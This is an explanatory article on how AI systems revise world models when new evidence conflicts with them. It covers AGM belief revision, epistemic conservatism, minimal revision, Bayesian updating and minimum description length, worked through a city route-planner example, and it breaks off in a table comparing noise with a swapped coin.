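# How AI systems should revise a world model when new evidence conflicts with it

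## What is a world model, and what does conflicting evidence ask of it?

A world model is an AI system's representation of how things are and what follows from what, which it uses to make predictions. A chess program's world model is its record of the board and its rules for moving the pieces. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text, and its world model includes whatever it has learned about cities, medicines and people. World models go out of date, and some contain mistakes from the start, so new evidence eventually contradicts them. Since the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists have studied how to respond under the name of belief revision, mostly for beliefs expressed as logical sentences. The problem looks different in a neural network, because its beliefs, meaning the things it represents as true, are stored in millions or billions of numerical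 weights, and nobody can delete a belief from them as they could delete a sentence from a list.

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint survey of more than 400 works, found that reinforcement learning researchers use it for a model of how actions change a situation, while computer vision researchers often use it for a video generator. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets a stricter test. Some simple function must be able to translate the network's internal state into the state of the world, and no function of the same kind may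 be able to do so from the raw input alone. A program that predicts every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table fails this test, even though its predictions are perfectly accurate. The broad definition is more useful for questions about revision, because a lookup table can also be wrong.

A route planner for a city on a river represents the streets, the two bridges and the usual travel times, and uses them to predict how long a drive will take. One morning it receives a message that North Bridge, which many of its routes use, is closed.

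Planners of roughly this kind exist in the laboratory. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on taxi rides through Manhattan, a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride listed an origin, a destination and the turns between them, and the network learned only to predict the next turn. Nearly all its predicted turns were legal. One version, trained only on shortest paths, found the true shortest path on 97 percent of new trips. But when the researchers forced detours by replacing that version's choice with another legal turn 1 percent of the time, its share of valid routes fell from 99 percent to about two thirds.

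New data conflict with a world model when the model gives them low probability because it contains something incompatible with them. The planner may also have given low probability to a street missing from its map, but it can add the street without removing anything. To record that North Bridge is closed, it has to replace the entry that says the bridge is open.

### Four aims and their measures

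Accuracy is how well the revised model predicts data it has not yet seen. The usual measure is the average log loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what happened. If the planner gave a 0.99 probability that the bridge was open and the bridge is closed, the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If it had given even odds, the loss would have been 0.69. The test data have to be new because a system can memorise the one message about the closure and still send a driver coming from a different street to the bridge.

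Stability is how much of what the system knew before the revision it still knows afterwards. One can put a set of questions to the old model, keep those it answered correctly, and count how many the new model still gets right. A finer measure is the KL divergence, which gives the distance of one probability distribution from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P holds the old probabilities and Q the new ones. Suppose the planner gave a probability of 0.9 to crossing South Bridge in under five minutes and 0.1 to taking longer, and after the revision it gives 0.5 to each. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, where a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping P and Q in this example gives 0.51 nats. Any change in the probabilities makes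 the divergence positive, whether the planner has corrected an error or lost a correct belief, so as a measure of stability it should be applied to questions to which the new evidence is irrelevant.

A revised model is simpler when its description is shorter. "North Bridge is closed" takes one line, while a list of every route that no longer works takes thousands. For some systems, a count is enough to measure simplicity. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* describes an agent that looks for faults in an electronic circuit and always prefers the explanation with the fewest broken components. If a test result fits some of its current explanations, the agent keeps only those. If the result fits none, the agent replaces them all with explanations that fit but involve more broken components. Simplicity is harder to measure in neural networks, because ordinary training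 leaves the number of weights unchanged whatever the network learns.

A system's beliefs are consistent if they agree with one another and with what follows from them. Vafa and colleagues devised two measures of consistency that suit a route planner. The first tests whether the planner allows the same continuations after two different rides that end at the same corner and have the same destination. The second tests whether it allows at least one different continuation after rides that end at different corners. On the first measure, where a perfect map scores 1, the shortest-path planner scored 0.10 and a planner trained on random wanderings scored 0.50. The researchers also gave seating puzzles to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It solved every puzzle that had a single answer but scored 0.21 for consistency.

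Researchers dispute what such scores reveal about a model's stored beliefs. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found that the random-wandering planner contains an accurate map. From the network's internal activity, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. The planner went wrong mainly by losing track of its position on that map. When they artificially strengthened its signal for the current position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and the consistency score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. A model can therefore give contradictory answers because it uses an accurate map badly, in which case revising the map would not fix them. This explanation does not extend to the shortest-path planner, where the same test succeeded for only 12.7 percent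 of intersections.

The closed bridge is enough to set any two of the aims against each other:

- Accuracy and stability: further training on this week's detours improves the routes near the river, and may spoil routes in the suburbs that the planner had right.
- Accuracy and simplicity: if the closure applies only to lorries, and only at night, the rule that predicts best is longer than "North Bridge is closed".
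- Accuracy and consistency: the planner holds that bus 12 always crosses North Bridge and that bus 12 is running. It can restore agreement by concluding that the bus has stopped. If the bus company has in fact sent the bus round by South Bridge, the planner predicted better while it contradicted itself.
- Stability and simplicity: deleting the bridge gives the shortest map, and also throws away the bridge's length, weight limit and usual traffic, which the planner will need when the bridge reopens.
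- Stability and consistency: thousands of stored travel times presuppose the bridge. Leaving them alone preserves most of the old model and leaves it at odds with the closure.
- Simplicity and consistency: estimating every trip from straight-line distance takes a single rule, but it puts two houses on opposite banks a minute apart, which the planner's own map now rules out. Agreement would take a table of detours.

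### Four sources of conflict

How to balance these aims depends on why the message conflicts with the map. If the map was wrong all along because North Bridge is a footbridge that never carried cars, the planner should correct the entry for both the past and the present, along with whatever it inferred from it. If the map was right until engineers shut the bridge for repairs this morning, last year's travel times are still accurate for last year and will be useful again when the repairs end.

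The other possibilities concern the message. It may be noise, as when a traffic sensor counts no cars for ten minutes at three in the morning and reports a closure. Or it may come from an unreliable source, such as a shopkeeper who would like more traffic past the shop. Suppose the planner assigns a probability of 0.99 to the bridge being open, and a sensor is right nine times out of ten, whether the bridge is open or closed. One report of a closure multiplies the odds of a closure by nine, which raises its probability from 1 percent to about 8 percent. Three reports from independent sensors multiply the odds by 729 and raise the probability to about 88 percent. But if all three messages repeat one shopkeeper's claim, the second and third add no evidence. The planner can therefore deal with noise by collecting more data, but to deal with an unreliable source it needs a different source or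 a record of how often this one has been right.

*On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) uses "revision" for incorporating new information about a world that has stayed the same, and "update" for bringing beliefs up to date when the world has changed. The two can give different results from the same inputs. Suppose a planner learned last night only that at least one of two bridges was open, and learns this morning that North Bridge is closed. If nothing changed overnight, the planner should revise its beliefs and conclude that South Bridge is open, so it can send drivers there. If North Bridge closed this morning, the planner should update its beliefs instead. North Bridge may have been the only one open last night, so the planner can't conclude that South Bridge is open.

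Friedman and Halpern describe revision as deciding which beliefs to discard, and update as working out what change in the world led to the observation. They also showed that an agent using standard update explains every surprise by a recent change. A planner that only updated would treat the footbridge as a road bridge that closed this morning, and would still believe that last year's routes across it had worked. One that only revised would take this morning's repairs as proof that yesterday's crossings never happened.

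Dating each statement removes much of the difficulty, because a statement such as "North Bridge was open at 8:00 on 3 May" cannot later become false the way "North Bridge is open" can. Friedman and Halpern proved that once every statement carries its time, update satisfies nearly all the rules for revision. The only exception is the requirement that the agent rank all possibilities in a single order. But the agent still has to find the dates. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* gives the example of a reasoner that believes a bird has a broken wing. If new evidence shows that the wing is not broken, either it has healed or it was never broken, and in general the evidence alone is not enough to tell which. The planner would likewise need more evidence, such as last year's traffic counts or a notice giving the day the repairs began.

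Neither operation helps with noise or with the shopkeeper. In their standard forms, both accept the new statement as true and follow formal rules of minimal change to accommodate it. The system therefore has to decide whether to believe the message before applying either one.

### Three places to revise

A system can store a correction in its weights, in its prompt, or in a written record outside the network. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) treats the first two as versions of one operation, in which a foundation model (a large network with many uses) turns a dataset into predictions, whether it trains on the data or receives them in its prompt. In practice, the two differ greatly for a route planner built on a language model. If someone adds to the prompt that North Bridge is closed until 12 June, the correction takes effect immediately without changing the weights. It is lost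 when the conversation ends, so the planner will treat the bridge as open for the next driver unless someone adds the correction again.

A written record, such as a map database, a file of notes or a simulator in program code, lasts longer. People can read it, date its entries and undo a bad change. It has no effect until the system consults it, which for a language model usually means copying the relevant entry into the prompt. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) describes models in code as transparent but requiring much manual work to build and adapt, and models in a network's weights as more flexible but somewhat less explicit and less consistent over long exchanges.

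Changing the weights means further training. Training works on a loss, a number that is higher the worse the network's outputs are; the log loss above is one. Gradient descent reduces it by repeated small steps, each of which shifts all the weights in the direction that most lowers the loss on the current data:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers continue the training of an existing network on examples of the right output, here routes that avoid the bridge. In reinforcement learning the network tries things out and receives a reward, a score for progress on the task, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. The planner might earn its reward for arrivals on time.

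Both methods can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill through training on new data, because the weights that change for one route are also used for others. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) collects results showing that the order of the examples and the running averages kept by the training program both affect the final weights. Two copies of the planner could therefore train on the same reports about the same bridge and end up with different weights.

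Chu and colleagues propose a demanding standard for a system that revises its own world model. The system should trace the failure to a cause and store the fix in a lasting form, rather than as a temporary line in the prompt. It should also run regression tests, which check that what worked before still works, and be able to restore the old version. For the planner, such a test could use a few hundred old trips on the far side of the city that don't go near the river.

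## Is the smallest change to existing beliefs the best one?

Once the route planner accepts that North Bridge is closed, it still has to decide which of its other beliefs to change. Under most theories of belief revision, it should change as little as possible, a principle called minimal change. One of these is the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, revised July 2026) describes it as the dominant theory in the field.

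### The AGM theory

In AGM, an agent's beliefs form a set K of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from its members. If Cn(X) stands for all the consequences of X, then K = Cn(K). A planner that believes bus 12 is running, and that bus 12 crosses North Bridge whenever it runs, therefore also believes that the bus crosses the bridge today. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field, describe three operations on such a belief set:

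- Expansion, K + α, adds the sentence α and its consequences without checking for contradictions, so K + α = Cn(K ∪ {α}).
- Contraction, K − α, removes α, along with enough other sentences that α no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K * α, adds α and keeps the result consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision as contraction followed by expansion: K * α = (K − ¬α) + α, where ¬α means "not α". When the planner learns that North Bridge is closed, it first removes its belief that the bridge is open, then adds the belief that the bridge is closed.

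Eight postulates set out the conditions a rational revision must meet. In the table, ∈ means "belongs to", ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∧ means "and".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * α = Cn(K * α) | The new belief set contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | α ∈ K * α | The agent believes the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K * α ⊆ K + α | The agent adds nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs and the new sentence together. |
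| Vacuity | If ¬α ∉ K, then K + α ⊆ K * α | If the new sentence does not contradict the old beliefs, the agent gives none of them up. |
| Consistency | K * α is consistent if α is | Only a self-contradictory sentence can make the result contradictory. |
| Extensionality | If α ≡ β, then K * α = K * β | Two logically equivalent sentences lead to the same result. |
| Superexpansion | K * (α ∧ β) ⊆ (K * α) + β | Learning α and β together yields nothing that the agent could not get by revising by α and then adding β. |
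| Subexpansion | If ¬β ∉ K * α, then (K * α) + β ⊆ K * (α ∧ β) | If β is compatible with the result of learning α, learning both together yields everything that the two steps yield. |

When the new sentence is compatible with the old beliefs, inclusion and vacuity together require the agent to add it and keep all its old beliefs. But when the new sentence contradicts them, the postulates don't guarantee a small change. If α contradicts K, then K + α contains every sentence, so inclusion rules nothing out. An agent could respond to every contradiction by discarding all its old beliefs and keeping only the new sentence and its consequences, and it would still satisfy all eight postulates.

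The most disputed postulate for contraction is recovery, K ⊆ (K − α) + α, which requires an agent that removes a belief and then adds it back to regain everything it lost. Suppose the planner believes that bus 12 crosses North Bridge, and therefore that some bus does. It withdraws the belief that some bus crosses, so it must also withdraw the belief about bus 12. Later it learns that bus 7 crosses, which implies that some bus does. Recovery then restores the belief about bus 12, although the planner has no new evidence for it. Defenders of AGM can answer that this doesn't harm their account of revision, because contractions that violate only recovery still produce, through the Levi identity, revisions that satisfy all eight postulates.

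### Which belief should go?

Suppose the planner believes three things:

- A: bus 12 left the depot at eight.
- B: it is following its usual route.
- If A and B, then C: a bus that leaves at eight and follows its usual route has crossed North Bridge by half past.

The planner concludes C, that the bus has crossed. Then a camera on the bridge shows that it has not. The planner can restore consistency in three ways. It can give up A and conclude that the bus left late. It can give up B and conclude that the bus took another route. Or it can give up the rule and conclude that the bus left on time, took its usual route and is stuck in traffic. Each repair gives up one belief and keeps two, so the planner can't choose between them by counting the beliefs lost. Logic shows only that the three beliefs cannot all be true if the bus has not crossed. A cautious planner could refuse to choose and believe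 only that at least two of the three are true, but then it could not tell a passenger whether to wait.

In AGM, an agent chooses which beliefs to give up using an entrenchment ordering, which ranks sentences by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. If β follows from α, then β must be at least as entrenched as α, because the agent can't give up β and keep α. A conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its least entrenched part, because giving up that part gives up the whole. The planner has to give up the conjunction of A, B and the rule, so it gives up whichever of them is least entrenched. If it has the depot's log for A and years of timings for the rule, but has only assumed B, it will give up B and conclude that the bus took another route.

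Almeida and Casals note that the theory gives limited guidance on how to obtain this ordering from users, data or experts. Exact revision is also intractable in the worst case, and a belief set closed under logical consequence is infinite. Practical systems therefore usually store a finite list of sentences, called a belief base, and derive the rest when needed. Truth maintenance systems also record which beliefs support which. How the list is written affects which beliefs the system loses. If the planner stores "North Bridge is open" and "South Bridge is open" as two entries, it removes only the first when it learns that North Bridge is closed. If it stores "both bridges are open" as a single entry, it loses its belief about South Bridge too.

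### The case for conservatism

In *The Web of Belief*, the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and J. S. Ullian gave a well-known argument for small changes. They listed the virtues that make one hypothesis better than another and put conservatism first. *Interlude* (2012), a philosophy blog post, explains that a hypothesis is conservative if it interferes with few existing beliefs, and modest if it implies few others. A hypothesis should also be simple and general, meaning that it applies widely. The course notes *PHL220. Quine and Ullian, C5 and C6* add refutability, which means that some observation could show the hypothesis to be false.

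These virtues can favour different repairs. If one bus fails to cross the bridge, a breakdown is the conservative explanation, since it disturbs far fewer beliefs than the hypothesis that the city has abolished its buses. If thirty buses fail to cross, thirty separate breakdowns would preserve the planner's belief that the bridge is open, but a single closure would explain all thirty failures. Quine and Ullian would accept a more complicated part to get a simpler whole, so their list does not support always choosing the most conservative repair.

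Epistemic conservatism goes further and counts the fact that someone holds a belief as a point in the belief's favour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* distinguishes three versions. In one, holding a belief gives its content some positive standing. Another concerns whether to keep a belief, and the third uses existing beliefs to choose between hypotheses that the evidence supports equally. Vahid (2004), in *Varieties of epistemic conservatism*, doubts that the arguments for these versions support any single thesis. McGrath (2007) defends a version about when it is rational to keep a belief.

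One of the best arguments for conservatism about beliefs is that people often forget their evidence. Most people who believe that E = mc² can no longer say where they learned it or what supports it, yet it seems unreasonable to ask them to stop believing it. A trained network is in a similar position, because it normally keeps no record of the examples that shaped its weights.

The philosopher Richard Feldman objected to conservatism with the case of a detective who has equally good evidence against his only two suspects, Lefty and Righty. If the detective read Lefty's file first and came to believe that Lefty did it, conservatism seems to let him keep that belief only because of the order in which he read the files. Kevin McCain replied that the detective should suspend judgment, because equally strong evidence for an incompatible belief defeats the first one if the alternative fits his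 other beliefs just as well. Critics also say that nobody can test the principle, because every real belief is linked to memories and other beliefs. Holtrop answers in *Epistemic Conservatism beyond mere belief* that one can judge the principle by how well it fits people's firm intuitions about when to keep a belief.

### Objections to the postulates

Friedman and Halpern argue in *Belief Revision* that a belief set contains too little information to determine a revision. Suppose two planners both believe that North Bridge and South Bridge are open, and both learn that at least one is closed. One planner was surer of North Bridge and keeps that belief, while the other was surer of South Bridge and keeps that one. Both conclusions are reasonable. Friedman and Halpern accept that AGM can handle a single revision by giving each planner its own revision function with its own entrenchment ordering.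 But they point out that AGM returns a new belief set without a new ordering, so it doesn't determine how to resolve the next conflict. Later theories address this by revising the ordering itself, and the eight postulates carry over to them with small changes.

However, "smallest change" becomes ambiguous once a theory revises an ordering of possible situations. Craig Boutilier's method, which later authors call minimal revision, ranks these situations by plausibility. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. When it makes an observation, it moves the most plausible situations that fit the observation to the top and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged.

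Friedman and Halpern repeat an example from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl that shows the drawback of making the smallest change. A strange animal looks like a bird, so an agent with no prior opinion moves all the bird situations to the front of its ranking. On closer inspection the animal is red, so the agent moves the red-bird situations ahead of the rest. Among mammals, red and non-red are still tied. When an expert says the animal is a mammal, the tied mammal situations move to the front together, and the agent stops believing that the animal is red. Another method, lexicographic revision, moves every red situation ahead of every non-red one. It changes more of the ranking but keeps the belief about colour.

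The success postulate raises a different problem. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a tiny novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land together. One trial will probably not persuade her that weight makes no difference, yet success requires an agent to believe whatever it revises by. Gärdenfors replies that an agent should revise only by sentences it has already accepted. This preserves the postulate, but the theory then doesn't cover how the agent decides what to accept. Friedman and Halpern suggest that an agent with an unreliable sensor could treat the sensor's reading as what it has learned, and infer the state of the world from it.

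Goodman and Salow's *Belief revision normalized* gives a counterexample to Vacuity, the postulate that seems hardest to doubt. Vacuity only forbids giving up beliefs that the new evidence doesn't contradict. Suppose a bag contains either five red and five black balls, or six red and four black. You draw a ball, note its colour, put it back and repeat. The bag in fact has six red balls, and after enough draws you have enough evidence to believe so. The draw that first gives you enough evidence must be red. Suppose the next ball is black. You had not ruled that out, since four of the ten balls are black even in the bag you believe you have. But you should now stop believing that the bag has six red balls.

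Drawing a red ball multiplies the odds of the six-red bag by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and drawing a black ball multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Together they multiply the odds by 0.96. After the black ball, the evidence for the six-red bag is therefore slightly weaker than it was before the decisive red ball, when it was still too weak for belief.

A defender of AGM could say that you should only have assigned probabilities to claims about the bag, without believing any of them. Goodman and Salow reply that if no number of draws can justify a belief here, it is hard to see how science could justify any belief that goes beyond its data. They also prove that vacuity's ban on giving up beliefs holds under three conditions: new evidence never alters how normal one possibility is compared with another, any difference in normality is large enough to matter, and all possibilities can be compared. They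 recommend treating such principles as useful idealisations that fit some cases and not others.

### Does minimal revision find the truth?

Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, asked whether an agent that always makes the smallest change to its beliefs will eventually settle on the true situation. In the basic version of their model, the agent receives an endless stream of true observations that includes everything it could observe. If the agent starts by treating all possible situations as equally plausible, minimal revision succeeds whenever each situation has some finite set of observations that no other situation would produce. It can therefore solve any problem with finitely many possibilities in which the agent can observe both that something is the case and that it is not.

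Making the smallest change can fail when the agent receives only positive observations. Suppose a delivery van serves the north bank only, the south bank only, or both, and a planner receives sightings of the van but no reports of its absence. To identify a van that stays on one bank, the planner must initially rank both "north only" and "south only" above "both banks". If the van actually serves both, each sighting in the north makes "north only" rank first and each sighting in the south makes "south only" rank first, so the planner alternates between two false beliefs forever. An agent that uses conditioning, which deletes every possibility an observation contradicts, would identify "both banks" after one sighting on each bank.

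Baccini and colleagues then allowed finitely many false observations, each corrected by a later one. Under these conditions, minimal revision can fail even with finitely many possibilities and both kinds of observation. In their counterexample, applied to the two bridges, North Bridge is open, South Bridge is closed, and the planner starts with no opinion about either. It receives two false reports, that South Bridge is open and that North Bridge is closed. Then it receives a true report that North Bridge is open, followed by an endless run of true reports that South Bridge is closed. It comes to believe that South Bridge is closed but permanently loses its correct belief about North Bridge, for the same reason that the agent forgot the animal was red. A defender of minimal revision could fairly reply that one more report about North Bridge would fix this. Conditioning does worse, because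 the first false report permanently deletes the true situation. Lexicographic revision ends up where it would have been without the corrected errors, so it can still reach the truth.

The philosopher Gregor Betz simulated groups of agents to test a maxim associated with Quine, that agents should give up as few beliefs as possible when evidence goes against them. He varied how strictly the agents followed the maxim and concluded that groups seeking the truth should not be conservative in this sense.

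### How people revise

People often change their beliefs more than they need to. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues ran three studies with everyday versions of the bus problem (*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, 2025). In one, participants read that worried people find it difficult to concentrate, that a particular person was worried, and that this person had no difficulty concentrating.

In the first study, 62 people explained the contradictions in their own words. Of the 499 explanations the researchers could classify, 83 percent changed or dropped the general rule rather than the particular fact. Participants suggested, for example, that some people have good ways of coping with worry. In the second study, 60 people received such explanations from a source described as trustworthy and then chose which beliefs to keep, alter or discard. Of 483 classifiable responses, 86 percent were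 what the researchers called non-minimal, usually because they changed the rule.

The researchers called these revisions non-minimal because a rule carries more information than a single fact. Defenders of the classical theory need not accept that measure, since standard methods for revising a belief base treat dropping the rule and dropping the fact as equally good, as Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge. The first two studies therefore show which revision people prefer, but not that people change more than necessary.

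The third study tested this more directly by replacing each general rule with four statements about particular cases, so that the researchers could count the changes. Another 60 people gave 472 classifiable responses, and in 67 percent of these they changed more statements than consistency required. Participants averaged 2.14 changes in the simplest problems, where one was enough, and 3.81 in the hardest, where two were enough.

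A defender of minimal change could reply that the participants in this study had also read an explanation of the contradiction. If some people cope well with worry, that is a reason to doubt the other cases as well as the one that caused the contradiction. The smallest revision that accounts for both the contradiction and its explanation may therefore be larger than the researchers' minimum. The studies also describe what people do, which doesn't settle what people or AI systems should do.

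### Incoherence as a warning

Sometimes the best response to a conflict is to keep the old beliefs and question the evidence. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light between CERN and a laboratory in Italy. Most physicists doubted the result because it contradicted relativity, and investigators later traced it to a faulty fibre-optic connection. The same caution can keep an error in place. Robert Millikan's 1913 measurement of the electron's charge was slightly off because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air, and for decades physicists played down more accurate results that disagreed with his.

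Trpin and Justin, in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, simulated this kind of caution. They created a small world with four related facts: whether it is cloudy, whether it rains, whether a sprinkler is on and whether the grass is wet. Their agents knew which facts influenced which, but had to learn the probabilities from batches of observations. Ordinary agents updated on every batch. Coherence agents rejected a batch if it would make their picture of the most likely situation less coherent. One of the three measures of coherence in the study was

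P(A₁, …, Aₙ) / [P(A₁) × … × P(Aₙ)]

which is above 1 when statements are true together more often than they would be by chance. If a restaurant is crowded half the time, noisy half the time and both 40 percent of the time, the two statements score 0.4/0.25, or 1.6.

After 50 rounds, the researchers measured each agent's error as the KL divergence between its probabilities and the true ones. When 30 percent of the observed values were randomly wrong and the agents' initial beliefs were close to the truth, coherence agents had an error 0.59 lower than ordinary agents. The advantage fell to 0.12 when the initial beliefs were much less accurate. With those less accurate beliefs and only 5 percent noise, coherence agents had an error 0.08 higher than ordinary agents, because they had rejected evidence that would have corrected them.

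Systematic bias removed the advantage. Some observations now came from a distorted version of the world, such as one a sprinkler manufacturer might present to play down how often rain wets the grass. In all 48 combinations of bias and initial accuracy in the four-fact world, coherence agents did no better than ordinary ones, and at worst their error was 0.14 higher. In some runs, coherence agents moved away from the truth while ordinary agents approached it, which suggests that the coherence agents were accepting biased batches and rejecting reliable ones.

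The gains under noise support conservatism less than they appear to. Ordinary agents fitted the noisy data as though every observation were correct, so an agent that started near the truth could beat them by learning less. Neither kind of agent estimated how noisy its evidence was or looked for the cause of a mismatch. In the OPERA case, physicists found the loose connection because the conflict with relativity led them to examine the equipment.

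## Can one score weigh fit, simplicity and past evidence?

An agent that meets surprising data can also treat noise and a change in the world as rival hypotheses and use probability theory to score each one. For example, suppose a coin landed heads in 48 of 64 tosses, then in only 4 of the next 16. The drop could be due to chance, or someone could have swapped the coin.

### Bayes' rule as a sum

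Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of data D:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the data came in. P(D|H), the likelihood, is the probability that H gives to the data. The result, P(H|D), is the posterior. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, take the negative logarithm of both sides, which turns the product into a sum:

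−log P(H|D) = −log P(D|H) − log P(H) + log P(D)

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so the most probable hypothesis is the one with the smallest sum of the other two. The term −log P(D|H) measures fit and is the log loss from the first section, summed over all the data. The term −log P(H) penalizes hypotheses that start out improbable, and it also favors simplicity if complicated hypotheses get low priors.

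The same penalty also accounts for past evidence. When a second batch of data arrives, the posterior from the first batch becomes the new prior, so a hypothesis that fit the first batch poorly starts with a larger penalty. Elastic weight consolidation, a training method for neural networks covered later, approximates this step.

The score needs no separate term for consistency, because an ideal reasoner derives every probability from a single distribution over hypotheses. If A implies B, then B is never less probable than A, before or after the update. A reasoner who broke the rules of probability by giving heads 0.74 and tails 0.30 would consider 1.04 a fair price for a pair of bets that together return exactly 1. Unlike an AGM belief set, the updated distribution also determines how to handle the next conflict. But an ideal reasoner must know everything that follows from each hypothesis,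 which no real system does.

### The weight of old evidence

Suppose a reasoner starts out treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule gives the next toss this probability of heads:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The reasoner predicts as though it had already seen two extra tosses, one head and one tail. After 48 heads in 64 tosses, the predicted probability of heads is 49/66, or 0.74. The 16 new tosses, with 4 heads, bring the totals to 52 heads in 80 tosses, and the prediction falls to 53/82, or 0.65.

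If the reasoner had instead seen only 6 heads in 8 tosses, the share of heads would still be three quarters, and the prediction would be 7/10, or 0.70. The same 16 new tosses would bring the totals to 10 heads in 24 and lower the prediction to 11/26, or 0.42. The predictions from the two starting samples differ by 0.04 before the new tosses and by 0.22 after them.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, a study of coin experiments on language models, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's content from its weight. The content is the current prediction, and the weight is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. For an ideal reasoner, the weight is the number of tosses behind the belief, which is 64 or 8 in these experiments. An instruction to treat the probability as exactly 0.74 whatever happens gives the belief infinite weight. People tend to neglect weight. As Li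 and colleagues note, Griffin and Tversky found in 1992 that people's confidence depends more on how strongly the evidence points one way than on how much of it there is.

A system that records only "heads: 0.74" has thrown away the counts it needs for the next revision. It doesn't have to keep all 64 results, because under the one-coin hypothesis the number of heads, k, and the number of flips, n, contain everything relevant. It would need the full sequence of results to check for a change partway through.

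### Description length

The computer scientist Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, arrived at a similar score from data compression. The number of digits needed to write down a sequence depends on the model one assumes produced it, so he proposed choosing the model that gives the shortest description. In its simplest form, the minimum description length principle (MDL) selects the model M with the smallest value of

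L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to describe the data using the model. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of fitting a curve to points on a graph. A more complicated curve takes more bits to describe, but it passes closer to the points, so the remaining errors are smaller and take fewer bits to describe.

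An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p. L(D|M) is therefore the fit term of Bayes' rule, measured in bits, and choosing a code for models amounts to giving each model a prior of 2^−L(M).

If the coin is fair, each toss takes one bit, so the first 64 tosses take 64 bits. A biased-coin model must also state the bias, which takes 3 bits if it is chosen from an agreed list of eight that includes 3/4. With a bias of 3/4, each head takes 0.415 bits and each tail takes 2, so the 48 heads and 16 tails take 48 × 0.415 + 16 × 2, or 51.9 bits. The total is 54.9 bits, about 9 fewer than for the fair coin. But with 6 heads in 8 tosses, the biased coin takes 3 + 6.5 = 9.5 bits and the fair coin takes 8, so the evidence doesn't yet justify the more complicated model.

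Minimum description length (MDL) favors simple models when data are scarce and selects more complicated ones as data accumulate. Grünwald uses this to answer a common complaint, which he quotes from Geoffrey Webb: "What good are simple models of a complex world?" He replies that MDL is a strategy for learning from small samples and does not assume that the world is simple.

Fit alone would often select the wrong model. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt compared two formulas, Fechner's and Stevens', for how bright a light of a given intensity looks. Each has two adjustable parameters. They generated small samples from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to them. Grünwald reports that Stevens' formula fitted better in 67 percent of trials, because it can fit more patterns. Counting parameters would not have revealed this difference in flexibility, since both formulas have two.

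The agreed list of eight biases was an arbitrary choice. A list of 1,024 would have taken 10 bits and raised the total to 61.9. A prequential code avoids the list by predicting each toss from the tosses before it and adding up the losses. With the rule above, the probabilities of heads, heads, tails are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/12. For any sequence with k heads in n tosses, the product is

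k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

This is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all possible biases. For 48 heads in 64 tosses, it gives a code length of 54.8 bits, 2.9 more than the 51.9 needed by someone who knew the best bias in advance. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the regret and treats it as a measure of the model's complexity. Because the code predicts each toss before using it, a short total also means accurate predictions of data not yet seen.

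### Noise or change?

The same formula can compare the two explanations of the sudden run of tails. If there was one coin throughout, it produced 52 heads in 80 tosses:

52! 28! / 81! ≈ 4.24 × 10⁻²⁴

If someone swapped the coin after toss 64, one coin produced 48 heads in 64 tosses and another, with its own unknown bias, produced 4 in 16:

(48! 16! / 65!) × (4! 12! / 17!) ≈ 1.02 × 10⁻²¹

The data are about 240 times as probable if there was a swap. But swaps are rare. Suppose the prior odds of one are 1 to 1,000. The posterior odds are then 240 to 1,000, or 0.24, and the probability of a swap is 0.24/1.24, or about 0.19. In bits, the comparison looks like this:

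| Hypothesis | Bits for the tosses | Bits for the prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin throughout | 77.6 | 0.0 | 77.6 |
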